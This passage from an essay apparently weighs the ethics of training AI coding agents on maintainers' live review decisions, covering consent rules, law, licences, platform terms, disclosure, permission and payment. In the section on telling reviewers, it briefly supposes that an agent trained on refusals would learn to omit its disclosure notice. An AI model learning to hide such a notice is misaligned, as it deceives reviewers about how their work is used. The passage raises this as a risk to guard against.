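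The public-data argument is convincing for archived decisions, because using them takes none of the maintainers' time and can't change what they decided. The argument is much weaker for live training, where the developer creates the review work as well as recording it, and chooses how many requests to send and which variations to try.

### What existing rules cover

The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* make almost the same distinction. Anyone may study public records of the kernel's development, but active research on developers' behaviour requires their explicit agreement and full disclosure. Developers have already consented to receive good-faith patches, but not intentionally flawed ones. The guidelines don't mention training. Sending an honest patch and using its outcome as a reward seems to fall within the existing consent, but varying the descriptions of similar patches to see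 which ones reviewers accept looks like an experiment on the reviewers. The guidelines also discourage surveys because they take up busy people's time and give them nothing in return. The same objection applies to an agent's developer who sends requests mainly to collect decisions.

These rules bind only people who deal with the Linux kernel. Other rules bear on the question less directly:

- *Research law.* In the United States, the main rules on informed consent cover research with federal funding. A company that trains a product with its own money usually falls outside them.
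- *Data protection.* In the European Union, a named maintainer's decision is personal data even when it is public. A developer needs a legal ground for using it, but that ground need not be consent.
- *Licences.* An open source licence lets people use and change the code. As Robles and German note, it doesn't give anyone a right to have a change reviewed.
- *Platform terms.* GitHub has long required a person to take responsibility for each automated account. Codeberg, a smaller host, recently banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service, according to Raskin and colleagues.

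Project policies could govern the use of reviewers' decisions to train agents, but they mostly cover what contributors submit. Hora and colleagues classified policies by six subjects, including disclosure and accountability, and none of the six was training on reviewers' decisions.

### Telling, asking and paying

Telling reviewers would be the easiest of these. An agent's request could state that the developer will use the outcome for training and name a contact. The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined their study because people react differently to an AI. A developer who wants useful patches has less of an excuse, since a correct patch would still be correct after disclosure. Some maintainers would refuse such requests, and the developer should discard those refusals instead of training on them, or the agent would learn to leave out the notice.

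Asking projects for permission first would protect reviewers better. A project could state in its contribution policy whether developers may train agents on its live decisions, and agents could avoid projects that have not agreed. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) recommends similar safeguards for experiments that send automated reminders to open source contributors, including a way to opt out and a limit on messages. Projects that agreed would probably be friendlier to AI than average, so their merges would be a poorer guide to what other maintainers want. A developer would also have to decide who can agree on behalf of a project with several maintainers, since one person's consent would commit the others' time.

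The developer would have to pay reviewers the same for a merge as for a refusal, because paying only for merges would amount to buying them. Paying for every review would also make each extra request cost the developer money. At $100 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $25, so an agent that sends a hundred careless requests would cost $2,500 in reviews, and one that sends ten careful requests would cost $250. If both got nearly the same number of merges, the developer would have a good reason to prefer the careful agent. But money could attract people who set up projects to collect fees. Some volunteers also don't want to turn a hobby into contract work, so they would need to be able to refuse both the payment and the requests.
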